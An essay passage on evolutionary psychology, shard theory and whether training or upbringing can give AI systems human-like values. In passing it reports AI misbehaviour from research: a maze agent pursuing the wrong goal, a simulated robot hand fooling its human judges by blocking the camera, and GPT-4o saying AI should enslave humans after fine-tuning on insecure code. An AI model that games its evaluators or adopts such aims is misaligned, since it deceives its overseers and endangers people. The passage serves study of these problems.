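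In the interview, Pope described an experiment that bears on this without appealing to biology. Researchers trained a program to get through mazes from the bottom left to a piece of cheese at the upper right. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the upper right. A group led by Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, later found that the program went to the cheese if it was nearby and otherwise headed for the corner. The researchers had rewarded finding the cheese, but the program learned a behavior that only partly matched that goal. Pope emphasizes how orderly the result was, since the program kept doing in testing what it had done in training. He thinks developers can learn by trial and error how such habits carry over to new situations. That seems reasonable for habits they can observe safely, but less so for what a system would do with powers it has never had,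 which is what worries Soares.

Pope's argument also depends on how developers use AI. If a system kept learning for long stretches after training and nobody checked what it learned, training would have supplied only the starting point, as genes do for an animal.

Others have questioned the analogy between evolution and AI training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of a breeder, who chooses the trait. Breeders have made dogs friendlier than wolves, but selecting for flat faces also gave bulldogs narrow airways, so they struggle to breathe. *Evolution Solved Alignment* denies that evolution failed, since human intelligence has enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. That is true so far, but it doesn't show what people would do with more power over their own biology. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one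 speaker doubts that people who could upload their minds would bother to keep DNA. The other replies that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer the analogy in place of evidence. The analogy does seem better suited to showing that a gap between training and goals is possible than to estimating its size.

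### Why humans are so alike

Yudkowsky also borrowed Tooby and Cosmides' argument that people everywhere must share the same basic mental design, which they derived from the way sex mixes genes. Building a complex adaptation takes hundreds or thousands of genes that work together. A child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so any combination that differs from person to person breaks up in the next generation. They compared this to building a car engine from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts, which can vary freely in colour but not in shape. They had worked out the argument two years earlier in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, where they used it to reconcile a universal human nature with each person's genetic uniqueness.

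Yudkowsky gives a worked case in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten has each of them, independently of the rest. The chance that somebody has all six is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Someone who has one of the genes will have the other five only once in 100,000 cases, so the gene almost never does its carrier any good, and selection hardly favours it. Even the lucky person with the full set can't reliably pass it on. With one copy of each gene, and a partner who has none, only one child in 64 would inherit all six. If 99 per cent of people had each gene, though, about 94 per cent would have the whole set.

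Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly everyone has A, gene B can spread even if it works only alongside A, and then gene C can spread even if it needs both. By then a change to A would probably spoil B and C, so A stays as it is. Yudkowsky compares genetic variation to a thin froth on top of a deep, still pool of genes that nearly everyone shares.

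In this essay, Yudkowsky doesn't name Tooby and Cosmides and relies on the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals. But he had already made the argument in the 2002 paper, where he drew on the chapter. He calculated there that if five parts of an eye each had a 20 per cent chance of being present, the odds of having all five would be one in 3,125.

Yudkowsky wanted readers to see that their experience of other minds is very narrow. Everyone they have met has had much the same emotions, so they take joy and anger for granted in any intelligent being, much as they assume that a room will have oxygen in it. He blames this habit for film robots that stay calm and logical until enough stress makes them lose their temper and show it with a human facial expression. An AI has no human ancestors, and its designers can change many parts at once, which evolution can't. The argument therefore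 gives no reason to expect human emotions in an AI, but it doesn't rule them out, since an AI might acquire them in some other way.

The biological argument is sound for machinery whose parts have to fit together, but Yudkowsky states it too strongly when he says that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal". A commenter replied that if a fifth of a population has gene A, a gene B that depends on it can still spread, provided B does no harm in everyone else, although selection for B is five times weaker. Yudkowsky also allows only one exception, the difference between the sexes. Another commenter mentioned the giant cuttlefish, in which some males pass themselves off as females. Such cases weaken the argument less than they seem to, because every member of a species can carry the machinery for several forms, along with a switch between them. For example, men carry nearly all the genes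 for building a uterus. Tooby and Cosmides were more careful than Yudkowsky, and allowed for "thin films" of adaptive variation on top of the shared design.

The more important limit is that the argument allows for large differences of degree. Height is the best-studied example. Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, linked it to about 12,000 genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Everyone has the machinery for growing a skeleton, and the variants make people slightly taller or shorter. Many psychological traits seem to vary in the same way. A commenter gave the example of pity, saying that even if everyone has the capacity for it, some people feel a great deal and a few feel none. People who share the same machinery can therefore differ greatly in what they care about and how much.

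### Can a good upbringing make an AI kind?

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky disputed a proposal he had often heard, that developers could make an AI kind by raising it lovingly, like a child. The title comes from a television show in which a spaceship captain finds the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids. He pries it off and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky saw a loving upbringing as a similar lever, which helps make children kind because they have machinery that responds to it.

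Yudkowsky cites the chapter here, and his reasoning closely follows its argument that environments affect an organism only through the organism's own design. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold. People notice the weather rather than the machinery because only the weather changes. The machinery also doesn't always copy its input. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole with a full grammar, though linguists dispute how much of that grammar comes from the children. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine that cared only about making paperclips would still care only about that if the kindest of parents raised it. He thought it would be easier to program an AI to be kind whatever happened to it than to program it to become kind if people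 treated it well.

Yudkowsky assumed that such machinery could come only from natural selection or from programmers who wrote it line by line. One of his examples was the AI programs of the time that stored statements such as "apple is a fruit", in which the word "apple" was a lever with nothing attached to it. Language models have since acquired a good deal of machinery by learning to predict what people will write. A language model can explain how to peel an apple, or what it means to call someone a bad apple. To predict people's words, it also has to keep track of how they respond to kindness, insults and betrayal. But it learns to continue the words of cruel people as well as kind ones, so its developers still have to get it to behave like the kind ones.

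Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to do this partly by describing a good character. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why, though it kept some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. In 2008 this would have been an example of a detached lever, because explaining why honesty matters can only work on a system that can already follow the explanation.

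There is some evidence that descriptions of good conduct do affect how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers on their tests from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

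In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security holes. The model then began to give malicious advice on matters unrelated to code and to say that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, although the code was the same.

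This result supports Yudkowsky's general point but counts against his particular prediction. The model went beyond copying the examples and responded to what they suggested about the character of whoever was writing the code, much as a child might draw conclusions from a parent's dishonesty. So it does have machinery that responds to upbringing, and it got most of that machinery from human text, without anyone programming it. But the response surprised the people training it, and took only a few thousand examples to bring out.

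AI developers also don't need to reproduce a human childhood in full. Yudkowsky thought it would be stupid to build an AI that tests its limits by being naughty when it could ask. Pope wants AI systems to form values in roughly the way people do, but he told Filan that some features of the brain are better left out, such as a person's ability to change their whole moral outlook without any outward sign. Anthropic does not rely on upbringing alone. Under its constitution, the model should generally avoid undermining human oversight even when this conflicts with ethics, because training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

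## Does shard theory bring the blank slate back?

If training an AI resembles learning within a human life, as Pope argues, it helps to know how people acquire their values. In 2022, he and Alex Turner proposed an answer called shard theory. On their account, people inherit a way of learning and some fairly crude reward circuitry, the brain circuits that signal when something good or bad has happened, and use these to learn their values. They wrote that human values are not "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied within weeks that this was a relatively blank-slate theory and that the evidence was against it.

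### How a value forms

Pope and Turner assume three things about the brain. First, most of its circuits learn from scratch, meaning their connections start out close to random and become useful only through experience. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and builds a model of the world by doing so. Third, it learns by reinforcement, so when the reward circuitry fires, the thoughts and movements that led up to it become more likely in similar situations.

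Shard theory's main example is a baby who comes to want juice. The baby flails, happens to get some juice in its mouth, and an innate circuit responds to the sugar. The brain then strengthens whatever was active just before, perhaps reaching for the pouch in front of it. After enough repetitions, the sight of a pouch makes the baby reach for it. This learned influence on decisions is called a *shard*, and it is active only in situations like the ones where it formed.

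Meanwhile the baby's model of the world improves, and it learns to expect that a pouch behind its back is still there. Turning round now gets it juice too, so the shard begins to respond to the belief that juice is near as well as to the sight of it. Once the child can plan, the juice shard favours plans that the child expects to end in juice, and it competes with other shards, such as one for a parent's approval. In this way the child comes to want juice without any gene that refers to it.

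CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, applies the same steps to friendship. When a friend smiles, the reward circuitry responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. But this only works if smiles are innately rewarding. The more such innate rewards the theory needs, the less blank its slate is.

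Because shards depend on context, Pope and Turner can explain some familiar inconsistencies. Someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child may never send money to save a distant one, since the sight of the child activates a shard that a charity's letter does not. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) thinks this emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but complains that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less tied to particular situations. Another reader objected that people learn most of their values through language, from concepts that their society has already worked out. These critics think shard theory gives culture too little weight, whereas a theory that revived the blank slate would be expected to give it a great deal.

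### Learning and steering

Much of the neuroscience in shard theory came from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026), he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. In the next essay of the series, *Two subsystems*, he calls these two parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem.

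Byrnes argues that learning from scratch is different from a blank slate. The learning part of the brain has innate rules for changing its connections, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns. In principle, he writes, it could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts that it does. The learned content also doesn't have to come from the surroundings. A bird might be born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one, and learn to sing it by trial and error. Most people would call the resulting song instinctive.

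The steering part reacts to the world directly. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, wired to another that makes them run. The steering part also sends the learning part its rewards, which is why squirrels and people learn different behaviors with broadly similar cortex. Byrnes lists many things that the human steering part contains, including fear of heights and snakes, responses to screams and to attractive landscapes, and the drives behind guilt, jealousy, love, loyalty and a sense of fairness.

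The evidence for this division is suggestive. Some researchers find that the brainstem controls most of what newborns do and that the cortex takes over gradually during the first year. Different areas of the cortex also look fairly similar, which makes more sense if each learns its job than if evolution programmed each one separately. Byrnes adds that the cerebellum has about 50 billion cells of one small type, and he finds it hard to see how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify all their connections. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had some four million waking seconds to learn. Byrnes says he is confident mostly because assuming the hypothesis has helped him explain so many facts, which is a weaker reason for anyone else to believe it.

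Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his synthesis remarkable. Its author has argued since 2016 that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals, each of which trains part of the cortex in what an animal of that species needs to learn. On that view, evolution could shape much of the brain's content even if the brain learns nearly all of it.

### Can genes make people fear death?

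Turner's argument against detailed innate values starts from a problem in AI. Suppose developers want a system that values trees. After training, the system will probably have some internal representation of trees, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will hold it. The developers therefore can't write code in advance that detects when that representation is active and rewards the system.

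The same problem arises with death. Children learn what death is, but the neurons that store the concept differ from one child to the next. Genes would have to specify the wiring before the concept existed, so Turner infers that no innate circuit can detect the thought of death and produce fear. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, gaining power and cheating on a partner. Genes can, however, wire a circuit that responds to a cute face, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place.

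One objection is that concepts may form in predictable places in the brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth use the areas that normally handle vision for other things, so their concept of a person is probably in an unusual place, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does.

Miller objected that Turner's reasoning would also rule out genes building hearts, which they do without needing to "scan" one. This misses the point, since a heart doesn't have to be connected to anything its owner has learned. Pope answered that the argument is compatible with genes shaping values and only limits how they can do so.

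A better reply is that genes could specify a concept through examples. One commenter imagined a genome that encoded the equivalent of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a simple process could find the neurons that responded most strongly to the pictures and connect them to a reward. The genome might identify death in a similar way, as what follows severe illness or resembles dreamless sleep. The method could be imprecise, as long as it worked in the situations that mattered to human ancestors.

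Another commenter pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and so learns what she looks like. The innate part is crude, but it creates a lasting attachment to something the duckling has to learn to recognise. Because it is crude, a duckling can also become attached to a person.

Turner accepted that such schemes were possible but thought them unlikely to explain much. He first put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events in this way below 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3. He allowed that genes might make the brain store the face a baby sees most often, but denied that this amounted to finding the concept of family. That distinction matters more for how brains work than for the blank slate, because an attachment to whoever fits the cues would still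 be innate, and would usually be to family.

### How people recognise a sibling

Kinship is a good test because nobody can perceive relatedness directly. In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that the brain keeps an estimate of relatedness for each familiar person. A higher estimate makes someone more willing to help that person and more disgusted by the idea of sex with them.

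Lieberman and her colleagues predicted that people's estimate of how closely they are related to someone depends on two cues. A child who sees their own mother caring for a newborn is very probably looking at a brother or sister. Younger siblings can't use this cue for older ones, because they weren't born when the older ones were newborns, so they should rely on how long they lived together while growing up. Lieberman and her colleagues argue that nobody could learn which cues to trust, since checking a cue would require already knowing who was related to whom.

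More than 600 people reported how often they helped a given sibling, how much they would be willing to do for that sibling, how disgusting they found the thought of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was. Among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more altruistic, more disgusted and more disapproving. Among people who had, altruism and disgust were high regardless of how long the two had lived together.

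In 128 pairs of a person and a younger sibling, having seen the mother care for the sibling as a baby correlated with altruism toward that sibling at 0.32, and at 0.22 after controlling for time spent living together. Time living together correlated with altruism at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after controlling for having seen the mother's care. Time living together also predicted people's feelings toward the sibling better than their beliefs about genetic relatedness did, even when they believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling.

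Turner would expect the result about beliefs. These feelings seem to respond to cues from childhood and depend rather little on the learned concept of a sibling. But the rest of the pattern is hard to explain with only crude rewards. Ordinary reinforcement could explain why years of playing together make people more helpful, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same years make them more disgusted by the idea of sex with each other, or why the length of time stops mattering for people who saw their mother with the other child as a baby.

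A separate estimate for each person also requires more than a simple reflex. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that in effect counts won fights and makes frequent winners more aggressive. That circuit needs one counter, whereas kin detection would need one for every familiar person, linked somehow to the learned ability to tell people apart. Shard theorists would need to explain how genes could produce this.

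The study relied on people's own reports, and Lieberman and colleagues could not assign children to different upbringings. The two cues were also strongly correlated, at 0.66, which makes their effects hard to separate. Stable families might produce both long coresidence and strict morals. To rule this out, the researchers looked at same-sex siblings and found that moral opposition to incest did not rise with years spent living together. But this comparison used 30 people, too few to exclude a moderate effect.

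### The kibbutz evidence

The older evidence comes from unrelated children who grew up together. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with one another. Israel's communal settlements, the kibbutzim, seemed to offer a natural experiment, because until the early 1980s most of them raised children of the same age in one house, where they ate, bathed and slept together.

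Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people from kibbutzim. His 1971 abstract, which PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* reproduces, reports no marriages within a peer group. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, gives the number as 14. The usual explanation is that those couples had not spent all of their first six years together. Few such marriages would be expected anyway, because a peer group was small and its members met plenty of other people, not least in the army. When John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985, he found that the number of marriages within peer groups was close to what one would expect by chance.

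Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system, and more than half recalled strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer. Almost none described aversion. Many said they had held back for fear of damaging the group. Interviewees can be led towards the answers researchers want, and Shor and Simchai did not ask how attracted the same people had been to outsiders, so growing up together may still have dampened attraction somewhat.

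Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim in 2012. Men reported less attraction to the women they had lived with longest as children, as Westermarck predicted, but women reported more attraction to the men they had lived with longest. Participants also condemned sex between siblings much more severely than sex between classmates, although classmates had spent more time together. Shor, who is reassessing his own study as well as a rival's, takes the harsher judgment of siblings as evidence that social rules matter more than proximity. That judgment also fits a system with two cues, because nobody had seen their own mother nursing a classmate. The result for women fits neither Westermarck nor the two-cue model.

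Evidence from Taiwan supports Westermarck somewhat better. Some families there adopted a young girl to marry their son later, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than others. Given this evidence and the 2007 study, an innate response to growing up together seems likely, but the kibbutz evidence doesn't show the strong, automatic aversion people often cite it for.

### Do heritable values refute shard theory?

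Miller's main evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically associated with their genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. The heritability of political values is about 40 per cent. Moral attitudes, religious belief and tastes in food are heritable too, and growing up in the same household often makes little difference.

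He also argued that if genes supplied only simple rewards at birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulated. Yet the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Brain imaging also finds heritable differences throughout the cortex, which he took to contradict the assumption that the cortex starts out random.

The critique surprised Pope. He already guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, and said that shard theory concerned how genes produce that variation. One way would be through heritable differences in learning. Mathematical ability, for example, is heritable, but presumably not because natural selection built a circuit for algebra.

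Byrnes finds twin studies convincing and offers an explanation for why heritability rises with age. In his example, Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she is much more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. Some innate rewards also change on their own, as sexual desire does at puberty. He thinks the cortex's large-scale wiring is innate and only the fine connections start out random. Similarly, a neural network for recognising images has a definite layout before it has learned anything.

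These replies show that heritability does not refute learning from scratch. They also show that the theory predicts little about heritability, since almost any figure short of complete genetic determination would fit it.

Tooby and Cosmides' distinction between shared design and genetic differences is another reason for caution, because heritability measures only the differences. Genes are the reason people have ten fingers, but most people with fewer have had an accident, so the number of fingers has low heritability. Jealousy could be part of every human's evolved design even if none of the variation in it were genetic. Conversely, a heritable preference for one political party would not mean that humans evolved to have parties. Miller's figures are good evidence that genes influence people's values, but they don't show whether that influence runs through hundreds of specialised mechanisms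 or a few adjustable rewards.

His stronger objection was that shard theorists didn't ask what values are for. An evolutionary psychologist studying jealousy would first ask what problem jealousy solved for human ancestors, and then look for a design that would have solved it. That method led to the prediction about mothers and newborns. Someone who asked only what genes can hard-wire would probably not have thought to check.

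### How close is it to the 1992 target?

By Tooby and Cosmides' standards, shard theory is a coherent form of environmentalism. It specifies the innate mechanisms that turn experience into values and what each one does. It also does not support Durkheim's view that social facts come only from earlier social facts. Each person's values depend on their own rewards and history, so two children in the same culture could end up with quite different shards.

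Calling shard theory a blank slate exaggerates, but it closely resembles an older psychological model that Tooby and Cosmides thought they had ruled out, a general learner with a few added drives. Shard theory adds prediction and a better account of planning, but it gives learning and innate drives much the same roles. One of its developers wrote in 2022 that he had not yet read much evolutionary psychology and expected to find most of it implausible, because he thought genes could not access learned concepts.

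Byrnes is harder to place. He likes evolutionary psychology but says its current form rests on a mistaken framework, and he lists Tooby and Cosmides among the opponents of his hypothesis. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe a mind "packed with content-rich adaptive problem-solving systems", each with its own concepts and rules of inference. Byrnes denies that the cortex contains such systems at birth, but his long list of innate social drives would fit their account of motivation. He estimates that describing a person's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or more. He says nobody has a gene for liking the Charles River or a neighbour called Dani, and Tooby and Cosmides never claimed that such specific likes are innate.

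His remaining disagreement with Tooby and Cosmides is mostly about where reasoning abilities come from. They expect specialised mechanisms for reasoning about cheats or objects, while he expects the cortex to learn such reasoning, guided by specialised rewards.

### What this means for giving an AI values

If shard theory is right that people acquire kindness through fairly simple rewards, developers might produce it in an AI by rewarding the right behaviour at the right moments, without reproducing the whole of human nature. Developers also have far more control over an AI's rewards than a parent has over a child's.

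Critics answered that rewards can teach the wrong lesson. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object because the people judging it could not tell that it wasn't holding the object. Defenders of shard theory replied that reward-driven learning is the only process known to have produced human values, so anyone who thinks it can't work in AI has to explain why it worked in people.

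Byrnes's explanation is that people start with social instincts and an AI would not. He points to highly capable sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual drives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he adds that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would certainly not begin to fight for justice. He concludes that researchers should prioritize designing reward functions and working out how human social instincts operate. Developers of a brain-like AI could put anything they liked in place of those instincts, and he thinks nobody yet knows what would make such a system care about people.

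The kin-detection results suggest that copying human instincts could be hard. A system that used the same cues as people do would be kind to whoever happened to fit them. Developers would want a system whose concern for people did not depend on cues such as having watched them grow up.

Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn mainly from reward. He thinks today's language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and he doesn't expect that advantage to carry over to the future systems. The difference between the two kinds of system is becoming less clear, since developers now also train language models with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

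Turner now focuses more on present-day models. He joined Google DeepMind, and in 2025 he argued that stories and essays about treacherous AI might teach models to behave treacherously, an effect Tice and colleagues later tested. In such models, the innate part is whatever the developers build in, and they can change the text a model is trained on as easily as what it is rewarded for.
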